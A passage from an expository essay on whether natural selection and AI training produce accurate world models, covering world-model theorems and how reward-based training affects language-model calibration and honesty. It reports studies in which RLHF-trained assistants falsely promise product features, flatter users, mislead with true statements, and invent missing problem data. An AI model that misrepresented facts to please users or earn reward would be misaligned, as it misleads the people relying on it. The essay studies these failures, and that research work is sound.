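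The frog could avoid this problem if its vision changed with each goal, so that pools looked one way when it was hungry and another when it was ready to breed. Berke and colleagues doubt that human perception works like this. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and know they are the same length. Berke and colleagues admit that this view of perception is controversial and make their argument conditional on it.

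Berke and colleagues then adapted the simulations that earlier work had used to support the interface theory. Each agent sees each of eleven resources, numbered in order, as either red or green. In each of 100 rounds, the agent meets between two and eleven of the resources, works out which colour has the higher average payoff under the current payoff function, and takes a resource of that colour. Agents reproduce in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the eleven colour assignments has a 0.1% chance of flipping in an offspring. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each number of payoff functions from 1 to 2,000, with 1,500 generations per run.

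A colouring counted as veridical if it kept the resources in order, so that every red resource was smaller than every green one or the reverse. Only 20 of the 2,048 possible colourings use both colours and meet this condition. With one payoff function, a veridical colouring was the most common at the end of 8% of the simulations, mostly because the best payoffs happened to lie towards one end. This share rose to 12% with five payoff functions, was over half by 200, and reached 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 functions, 82% of all agents divided the resources into five and six.

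This is good evidence that scoring agents only on their payoffs can produce perception that preserves the order of things in the world. But the accuracy is modest, since an agent with two colours can only learn to tell "low" from "high". The agent also always knows the current payoff function, as in the theorem that the simulations respond to. And the result for five payoff functions shows that a handful of goals may do very little to favour accuracy, because a colouring can be tuned to them.

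Whether order-preserving labels have an advantage also depends on the shape of the payoffs. In the patch example they have none, because all three ways of dividing the patches into two labels give the same average payoff of 6.44. They win in the simulations because Berke and colleagues drew the payoffs from smooth curves, so neighbouring amounts have similar payoffs and it makes sense to group them together. If payoffs had no relation to the order of the resources, the agents would have no reason to preserve that order, however many goals they had.

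Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, reaches a similar conclusion about vision. He argues that fitness beats truth only for animals with very few choices of action, and that the many movements vision guides require an accurate model of the surrounding space. In his view, the selection pressure on a choice depends on how often the animal makes it and how harmful a mistake is. Animals use their sense of space at every waking moment, and the geometry of space has stayed the same for over 500 million years while habitats have changed. He therefore expects evolved cognition to be most accurate about space and less so about things that change. He offers mostly informal evidence that real animals come close to the best possible model, such as a tiny insect's skill in landing on a rough surface, and he presents the claim as a hypothesis.

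### What a competent agent must encode

Machine learning has its own version of this dispute. A model-free agent learns which actions succeed without being trained to predict their effects. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that such agents could be intelligent, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that an agent which can reach a wide enough range of goals must encode a predictive model of its environment, however it was trained.

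They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to other states with probabilities that don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The agent always sees the current state and never acts at random. They define a world model as a set of estimates of all those probabilities, with a limit on how wrong each one can be.

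A goal can be to reach a state or perform an action now, at the next step, or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must satisfy

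$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\times P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

This is the regret bound. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would. From such an agent's choices alone, Richens and colleagues can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

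For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51. An agent that succeeds only 10% as often as the best one (δ = 0.9) could be wrong by up to 0.32 at that depth, but at a depth of 501 its error is also at most 0.1. Even a poor agent must therefore encode fairly accurate probabilities if it maintains this relative success rate on very long tasks.

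### Reading the probabilities off the choices

Suppose, for example, that a lever delivers food on 30% of pulls and we want to estimate this figure by watching the agent. We let the agent choose between aiming for at most r deliveries in ten pulls and aiming for more than r, and it shows its choice by its first move, say left or right. We repeat the offer with r = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

When r is 2, the chance of at most two deliveries is 0.38 and the chance of more than two is 0.62, so the best agent chooses "more". When r is 3, the chance of at most three is 0.65, so it chooses "at most". The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. A sloppier agent with δ = 0.4 might switch at r = 2, since 0.38 is just over 60% of 0.62, and the estimate would then be 0.2. It can't switch earlier than 2 or later than 3. More pulls and better agents narrow the range of possible estimates.

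Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on trained agents, in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

They also proved that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no model. Suppose one button opens a door 90% of the time and another 40% of the time. To open the door now, the agent only has to press the first button, and it would do the same if the figures were 9% and 4%. Like the two-label animal, it can succeed without telling the two cases apart because its score never depends on doing so.

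The proof is somewhat circular. Its goals are bets on how often a given event will occur, and of course an agent has to know how often something happens to bet on it well. It is less obvious that the set of bets can be so small. Although the theorem is stated for all goals up to a certain depth, the proof for any one probability uses only n of them. The theorem leaves open whether a real agent's training includes anything equivalent to these bets.

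### Randomness and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. We can still recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that acts partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin between two bets always wins at least half as often as the best agent, so at δ = 1/2 its choices may reveal nothing. When δ is below 1/2, we estimate the probabilities by finding the value of r at which the agent becomes more likely to choose one bet than the other. The error still shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials, but the estimates are worse than for agents that never act at random.

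He also showed that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. For example, the agent at the lever could choose between getting food on the next pull, which has a chance of 0.3, and getting no food in the next s pulls, which has a chance of 0.7 to the power s. With s = 3, the chance of no food is 0.343, so the best agent chooses that option. With s = 4, it is 0.240, so the agent chooses food on the next pull. These two choices show that the lever's chance of giving food is between about 0.275 and 0.318.

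The result also extends to partial observation, and holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals in the proof refer to the true states of the environment, whether or not the agent can recognise them. The best policy is to choose a bet with the first move and then move at random, since with unlimited time a random walk will reach every state often enough. The agent uses its knowledge only in the first move, and may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. He warns that the result may fail if slow success counts for less. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because an agent for which everything looks the same can then be optimal without knowing any of the true probabilities.

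That last case is close to Hoffman's. Berke and colleagues gave their agents payoffs that depended on real amounts, and Richens and colleagues gave theirs goals about real states. An organism scored only on what its own interface displays would gain nothing by representing anything behind the display. This seems unlikely for animals, because a predator is no less dangerous when its prey fails to see it. A machine whose training score depends only on signals it can influence is closer to Hoffman's case.

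### Models that keep only what pays

Some of the most successful reinforcement learning agents contain a learned model that was not trained to resemble the environment. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. It turns the current position or screen into an internal state and predicts how each possible move would change that state. It is trained to predict only three things: the reward, the eventual outcome, and the move that a search of the possibilities favours. The internal state doesn't need to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen.

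In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave a general account of such models, which they called value-equivalent. A planner evaluates a way of acting, or policy, by adding the immediate reward to the expected value of the states that come next. For a policy π that chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and a function v that assigns a value to each state, this is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big)$$

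Here r is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A model with its own versions of r and P is value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if it gives the same result as the real environment for every pairing of a policy with a value function. The model may be wrong about anything that makes no difference to these sums.

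A model that merges the patches with 10 and 90 units is value-equivalent as long as both give a payoff of 2 and lead to equally good futures. If their futures differ, the merged model can fail to be value-equivalent even with a single reward. Suppose that overnight a 90-unit patch dries to 50 units, a 50-unit patch dries to 10, and a 10-unit patch stays the same, while the daily payoffs for 10, 50 and 90 units remain 2, 10 and 2. Over two days, an animal gets a total of 4 at the 10-unit patch and 12 at either of the others. It should distinguish the 50-unit patch from the other two for a one-day visit, and the 10-unit patch from the other two for a two-day visit. An animal that makes both kinds of visit needs to distinguish all three amounts. Planning for different lengths of time therefore creates some of the same pressure as having several goals.

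Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model remains. To see why, consider a value function that is 1 for one state and 0 for all the others. Its expected value after an action is the probability of reaching that state, so a model that gets this value right for every action and every such function has every probability right. The argument about bets on the lever uses the same fact, but starts from the agent instead of the model. In 2021 they added that a planner with one fixed reward can act optimally with many different models, some of which ignore large parts of the environment.

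How much such a model leaves out depends on the task. Almost any piece can decide a game of chess, so a model that keeps only what matters for winning has to keep most of the position, while a model of a video game can ignore the scenery. The omissions matter when the model is used for something else. Jinke He, Thomas Moerland and Frans Oliehoek found in 2023 that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating ways of playing that did not appear in its training.

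### Breadth of goals and what it leaves out

Whether a process scores outcomes or predictions is a poor guide to the accuracy of what it produces. In the simulations of Berke and colleagues, natural selection scored only outcomes, yet most populations evolved perception that preserved the real order of things once there were enough goals. The shortest-path taxi models learned from prediction alone but lacked a reliable map. The first two premises of the proposed contrast can therefore be true without supporting its conclusion. A better guide is how many different errors would lower the score, which depends on the range of goals, the length of the tasks, and how closely the payoffs track real features of the world.

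Richens and colleagues assume a competent agent and derive what it must encode, so their theorems don't show that training will produce such an agent. Training may fall well short of that competence, or produce it only on the tasks that are scored. They point out that the agent need not learn rare transitions, because an error in a very small probability barely affects its performance. A general agent could thus be seriously wrong about an accident that happens once in ten thousand runs.

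Richens and colleagues also don't show that the agent has a world model in the sense used here, which requires an internal structure that the system uses. Their model is one an observer can work out from the agent's choices. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, although no part of it would represent the lever. Real networks are too small to store such a table, which makes a shared internal structure more likely, but this argument about networks isn't part of the proof. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their result doesn't establish what the agent uses the model for.

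Reaching many goals in one environment is also different from coping when the environment changes. Richens and Tom Everitt showed earlier that an agent which adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Reaching many goals in a single environment requires less. Suppose the needle on a gauge always moves at the same instant as the pressure in a boiler. An agent can predict perfectly how both respond to everything it does without encoding which of them drives the other. It could reach every goal it was given in that boiler room and still misread the pressure if the needle jammed.

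## What does reward-based training do to a language model's accuracy and honesty?

An agent that succeeds at many goals in the real world has to encode accurate probabilities. In reward-based training, a language model is scored on its answers, so what it learns depends on which answers the scoring rule rewards. A common rule gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance.

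### When guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability p of being right. Its expected score for giving that answer is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times 0 = p$$

and its score for "I don't know" is 0. Answering is better whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where p is 1/365. Now give two models the same 1,000 birthday questions, and suppose each has learned 600 of the dates. One admits ignorance about the other 400 and scores 600. The other guesses, gets about one more right, and ranks higher with 601 points, although it has also written 399 false dates.

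A penalty for wrong answers changes the result. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, which cancels and leaves p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the model's confidence exceeds t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and the guesser's score falls from 601 to about 202. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. (For t = 0.75, Kalai and colleagues print a cost of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

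Kalai and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain why models keep producing falsehoods after post-training. Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined grade every answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose training methods by their results on these tests will tend to choose ones that produce models that guess when unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state the threshold t in its instructions, as some school examinations state their penalties. One model could then do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above t.

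Their argument is about tests, but developers use the same rule as a training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise as the standard choice for training models to reason.

### Why the probabilities drift towards certainty

The 0-or-1 reward also changes how a model spreads its probability over answers. Suppose that in a group of questions that look alike to the model, the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. If the model writes A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). A model that matches the true frequencies, with q = 0.7, gets 0.58, while one that always writes A gets 0.70. The linear score in the rain example gives the same figures because it is equivalent to this reward, which therefore rewards the same exaggeration.

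Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove the general version. Expected accuracy is a linear function of the output probabilities, so unless the training objective also rewards variety, an optimal model can put all its probability on one correct output. In their experiment, they measured confidence by the probability the model gave to its own output. Training on correctness alone raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on problems from a mathematics competition. The model was badly overconfident before this training and somewhat more so after it. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, counting only cases where confidence was higher, grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

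After reward-based training, a model's output probabilities partly reflect choices about what to write, so a probability near 1 may no longer be a forecast. Similarly, a gambler who always backs the horse with a 70% chance of winning isn't making a mistake, but nobody can work out the odds from his bets.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known measurement comes from two charts in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were right, and afterwards they matched much less well.

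Nakkiran and colleagues later found the same pattern in other models. They measured confidence by how consistently a model gives the same answer. In more than 650 evaluations, many post-trained models were overconfident, unlike base models that answered directly. They also compared three versions of one Mistral model with 7 billion weights. The base model and a version further trained on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies was significantly miscalibrated. Training on example conversations uses the same log loss as pretraining, whereas preference training uses a loss that is not a proper scoring rule. Since post-training with log loss did little harm, the miscalibration in this case came from the change of loss.

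*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than training on examples did, but left the models overconfident, while training on examples gave much better calibration. The paper attributes the overconfidence to the fact that almost all the answers the models sampled during training already had high confidence, so there were few cautious answers for the reward to reinforce.

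Post-training can also make a model more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, on paraphrases of the same questions. The choice of paraphrase accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases.

Post-trained models are not overconfident on every task. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school mathematics, because their attempts often reached different answers even though the most common answer was nearly always right. They also point out that their theory predicts calibration after training with log loss, but not that other training must destroy it.

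### When the reward is approval

In RLHF a reply earns a high reward if the reward model predicts that raters would like it. Suppose a shopper wants a phone with a certain feature. As an invented scale, raters give 5 to a reply that promises the feature, 3 to "I don't know", and 0 to a promise that they discover to be false. If p is the probability that the phone has the feature and raters catch a share c of false promises, the expected rating of a promise is

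$$5\,\big(1 - c(1-p)\big)$$

A promise earns more than 3 on average whenever c(1 − p) is below 0.4. Its truth affects the reward only as far as raters can check it, so if they catch only 30% of false promises, a promise earns at least 3.5 on average, even when the model's information rules the feature out. If they catch 80%, a promise averages more than 3 only when p is above one half.

RLHF gives some reward for truth, because raters recognise many well-known falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and similar methods reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that RLHF rewards the appearance of knowledge and gives no reward for truth. Rewarding the appearance of knowledge over truth is worst where raters can't easily check a claim, such as a specific date or the contents of a private record.

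### A shopping assistant that promises too much

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in a virtual shop in *Machine Bullshit*, whose title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. A user sees only the prices of three products and asks an assistant about a feature. The assistant also has a table of the products' features. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left the entry blank. They compared Llama-3-8b with a version trained by RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, and a second language model classified the assistant's claims.

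| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80% of the trained model's replies received the highest satisfaction rating. The association between the table and the assistant's claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. The trained assistant promised missing features less often than present ones, so its claims still depended a little on the facts.

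To estimate what the model internally represented, Liang and colleagues put the question about the feature to it in multiple-choice form and took the probability it gave to the option that the statement was true. They then compared this "belief" p, a number from 0 to 1, with the claim y, which is 1 if the assistant asserted the statement and 0 if it denied it. Their bullshit index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{s(1-s)}$$

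Here r is the correlation between belief and claim, μ₁ is the average belief in statements the assistant asserted, μ₀ is the average belief in those it denied, σₚ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and s is the share of statements it asserted.

Suppose the model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others a probability of 0.1. If it asserts the first pair and denies the second, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it then also asserts one of the improbable statements, μ₁ falls to 0.63 while μ₀ stays at 0.1. With σₚ at 0.4 and s at 0.75, r is about 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42, although no belief has changed. A consistent liar, who asserts what he disbelieves and denies what he believes, has an r of −1 and also an index of 0, because his claims still depend on his beliefs.

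RLHF raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The trained model made many more positive claims, even where its measured belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it became confused about it.

The index alone can't establish that conclusion, because it would also rise if training scrambled the model's beliefs without changing its claims. One also has to compare the multiple-choice answers with the table. These answers are outputs too, but they are closer to beliefs than sales replies are because training did not reward them directly. A habit of saying yes could still spread to them.

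The design has other limits. The models were small, and the user could not check the shop's promises, so the figures apply to settings where checking is nearly impossible. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with assistants in 100 roles, RLHF raised the frequency of four kinds of misleading language by only about 8% to 10%. Another language model judged these cases. People rated some of them for comparison and agreed with one another very little, but when at least 80% of them agreed, the model's verdict always matched theirs.

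Counting false statements can miss part of the harm. One of the four kinds is paltering, in which a speaker misleads with true statements, for instance by praising a fund's past returns and omitting its risks. In the shop, Liang and colleagues estimated that paltering reduced the value users got from their decisions by 0.49 units before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user regardless of the facts. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five widely used assistants. In the human ratings that developers train on, they also found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Raters sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with a mistaken user over a correct reply. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) connects sycophancy with calibration,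 because a sycophantic model raises or lowers its confidence to suit the user.

The same paper cites 2026 work by Sanz-Guerrero and others on a related bias. Models trained to follow instructions were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared in the conversation as their own than when the user proposed it. This seems to be the opposite of sycophancy, but in both cases the model's confidence depends on who gave the answer, which has no bearing on whether it is right.

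### Errors in models trained to reason

Rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems avoids the difficulties with raters, since a program can compare an answer with the known solution. But a wrong guess still scores no worse than declining to answer, and in most training sets every problem has a solution.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how reinforcement learning affects how often a language model declines to answer. They had a language model make competition problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights declined at most 2% of these problems. In some cases, the rate had fallen by more than 80%. One model made up the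 missing number and then solved the resulting problem.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for declining those. The three larger models then declined between 73% and 90% of the unanswerable problems, while the smallest model's rate barely changed. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics mostly fell by a few percentage points, and by up to 10 points on one set of 40 problems.

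This reward trains a model to notice missing information but not to admit that a problem is too hard. Let u be the probability that a problem has no solution and s the model's chance of solving it if it has one. Answering earns (1 − u)s on average, and declining earns u. For a problem that clearly has a solution, u is zero, so the model should guess however small s is. The larger models also learned to decline unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so the results don't show whether these models would decline factual questions that they could answer.

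Correct final answers can also hide false reasoning steps. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that training large models only on outcomes made them state more falsehoods while reasoning. Under such training, the steps are like the beliefs of Plantinga's hominid Paul, because two errors that cancel receive the same reward as no errors. The paper proposes rewarding the factual accuracy of each step. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes growing evidence that reasoning models produce more falsehoods and lists cases where a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning.

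### Damage to the belief or only to the report

When a reward depends only on outputs, training can raise it by changing the internal state that represents the facts, or by changing only how the model turns that state into a reply. In the shop example, the second change looks smaller. The network needs only a general tendency to promise the feature, whereas corrupting its reading of the table would also harm any other task that uses the table. This is a reason to expect training to damage the model's reports more often than its beliefs, but the reward does not protect a belief that no scored output depends on.

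Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights, rewarding it only for correct answers. They asked it to state its confidence in each answer and compared that confidence with signals from inside the model. The table gives the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

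| Source of the confidence figure | HotpotQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 50% | 47% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 72% | 52% |
| Linear probe on the activations | 55% | 65% |

In each subject, at least one internal signal separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence did, so the model contained some information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect. No signal worked well on both subjects, though. The stated confidence was nearly as uninformative before the training, at 54% and 56%, so reward-based training did not cause most of the gap between it and the internal signals.

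Comparing the same internal state before and after training would give better evidence. In the shop example, researchers could train a probe on the original model to detect whether it represents the product as having the feature, then apply the probe to the RLHF version. They could also change that state, as in the Othello experiments, and check whether the assistant's claims change with it. Another test would give the trained assistant a task with no customer to please, such as writing a stock list from the same table. If the list correctly left out the missing feature, the training had damaged only what the assistant tells customers.

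Joshi and colleagues found that training a model on truthful answers about some facts made it more truthful about unrelated ones, which suggests that a model can give false reports while still having accurate information. But the model had picked up its falsehoods mainly from imitating text, so the experiment doesn't show that accurate information survives long training on approval.

An accurate internal probability helps a user only if the model's wording reflects it. DeVilling describes a model that is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and always writes "The answer is X". Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a reader who takes its sentences at face value will be misled on 30% of those questions.

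### Rewards that pay for honest confidence

A scorer can reward honesty about uncertainty by using a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best by reporting her actual probability. Damani and colleagues had a model write an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

$$R = \mathbb{1} - (q - \mathbb{1})^2$$

where 𝟙 is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

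$$p - \big[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\big] \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so honest confidence is best. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

The Brier score alone would not achieve this, because a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense with a confidence of zero. With honest confidence, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. Replacing the Brier term with log loss causes a similar problem, because log loss penalizes uncertainty more heavily. An answer with an even chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while nonsense would score 0. By this calculation, an honest attempt would score above zero only when p is above about 0.65.

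Damani and colleagues trained a base model on HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one, and a third with neither. They tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
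|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward appears to improve calibration on the questions the model trained on, but an overconfident model's calibration error falls automatically when more of its answers are right. The error grew on unfamiliar questions, where accuracy hardly changed. The combined reward nearly removed the error on HotpotQA and halved it elsewhere. The remaining 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to an unfamiliar question that couldn't all be right.

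Researchers disagree about whether rewarding honest confidence lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that the combined reward gave lower accuracy than rewarding correctness alone on hard mathematics problems. They prove that while a model is overconfident, changes that raise its accuracy tend to raise its confidence too, so the two parts of the reward push the weights in opposite directions. This is compatible with the p² result, which describes the best possible model, not how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues instead reward the reasoning and the statement of confidence separately. This cut the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as training on correctness alone. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combined reward but has the model state its confidence during the reasoning as well as after the answer.

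*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, without squaring it, but this would encourage the overconfidence it is meant to prevent. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.7 gets an average penalty of 0.42, while a confidence of 1 gets only 0.30. The absolute difference does work if the target is the share of right answers among many attempts at the same question, because a confidence of 0.7 then matches a target near 0.7. Ma and colleagues use such shares as part of their training signal.

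### Rewards that check the work

The reward can also depend on truth through the way outputs are checked. When a program compares each answer with the known solution, the model is rewarded for correct answers, which is why accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Proof-checking software is stricter because it accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so one invalid step loses the whole reward. Software tests fall between the two, since they show only that code works on the cases tested, and the model earns the same reward even if its code fails on others.

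All these checks need questions whose answers can be verified. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* notes the same obstacle for calibration penalties, since most open-ended requests have no answer key. Training can therefore reward truth only in domains with answer keys, and has to rely on the resulting habits carrying over to other domains.

### Learning when not to answer

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, with this kind of penalty for wrong answers. For a threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with every score multiplied by 1 − τ, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds τ. In an earlier round of experiments with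 three models and two sets of questions, models trained with such a penalty always scored better on this rule than models trained with the 0-or-1 reward.

The main experiment used trivia questions and thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. When the threshold was given only in its instructions, the original model answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. After reinforcement learning, four variants answered between 28% and 46% of the questions and got between 22% and 31% of those answers wrong. This was a large improvement, but their average scores were still close to 0, the score for never answering. The best training recipe varied across three repetitions with different random starting points.

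Part of the difficulty is how training uses the penalty. The procedure samples several replies to a question and rewards each one according to how much better it scored than the others. A right reply scores exactly 1 point more than a wrong one whether τ is 0.6 or 0.9, so the size of the penalty affects the weights only if at least one sampled reply is "I don't know". An overconfident model seldom gives that reply.

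Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged. They trained a separate copy to estimate whether an answer was right, and showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. Compared with a filter that used the original model's judgement, this raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The copy learned by prediction, using log loss on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. Its training data and procedure differed from those of the reinforcement learning runs, so the experiment doesn't fairly compare the two methods.

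The gain did not fully carry over to a second question set, NQ-Open. The separate copy let through fewer than 10% of the answers on NQ-Open, 43% of those were wrong, and the system scored slightly below a program that never answers.

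## Is the contrast between prediction and selection as sharp as the argument needs?

Terven and colleagues did better with a filter that learned by prediction than with models that learned from rewards, as we would expect from the three-premise argument. But scoring predictions is less distinct from scoring outcomes than it seems, and some philosophers think the argument ranks the stages in the wrong order.

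### Pretraining scores only outputs too

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, describes gradient descent and natural selection as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". If false beliefs can survive in an animal because selection acts only on behaviour, it seems they can also survive in a network, because the loss depends only on its output.

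The likeness is closest for reward-based learning. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, describe a simple learner that picks among several responses at random and gives a response more weight each time it succeeds. If we read the weights as shares of a population and the rewards as numbers of offspring, the same process describes natural selection. A standard rule for the share of type i in the next generation is

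$$x_i' = \frac{x_i f_i}{\sum_j x_j f_j}$$

where $x_i$ is its present share and $f_i$ its average number of offspring.

Under this rule, the payoff can still measure prediction. Suppose a plant's seeds survive a wet year only on high ground and a dry year only on low ground, and 70% of years are wet. One type of plant drops 70% of its seeds on high ground and another drops 90%. Over ten years, seven of them wet, the first type grows in proportion to 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ and the second in proportion to 0.9⁷ × 0.1³, so the first grows 4.6 times as much. If the two types were equally common at the start, the first now makes up 82% of the plants. A type's long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the share of seeds it put in the right place, which is the negative of the log loss. Natural selection can therefore apply the same strictly proper score as pretraining while acting only on survival,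 even to a plant, which has no beliefs.

The defence of pretraining therefore has to rest on what the process scores and in how much detail. There are few ways for a forecast to be wrong and still score well, whereas many combinations of belief and desire would make a hominid run from a tiger. The encounter with the tiger also has only about two outcomes, while a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 probabilities at every position in the text. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* draws a similar contrast in capacity. Natural selection gained only a few bits per generation and had to fit them all into a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent calculates a correction for every one of billions of weights after each batch of text.

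But the greater capacity also has a drawback. A genome is too small to list beliefs one by one, so it has to build a general ability to learn, and Law's reply to Plantinga is strongest for general abilities. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of separate patterns. *If Anyone Builds It* offers the "wild guess" that one large public model of 2024 was mostly a collection of fairly shallow, heavily overlapping memorised patterns. The taxi models trained on shortest paths seem to fit that description. Detailed scoring corrects more errors, but a large network can correct many of them separately, without forming the single accurate picture that would correct them together.

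### Brains also learn by predicting

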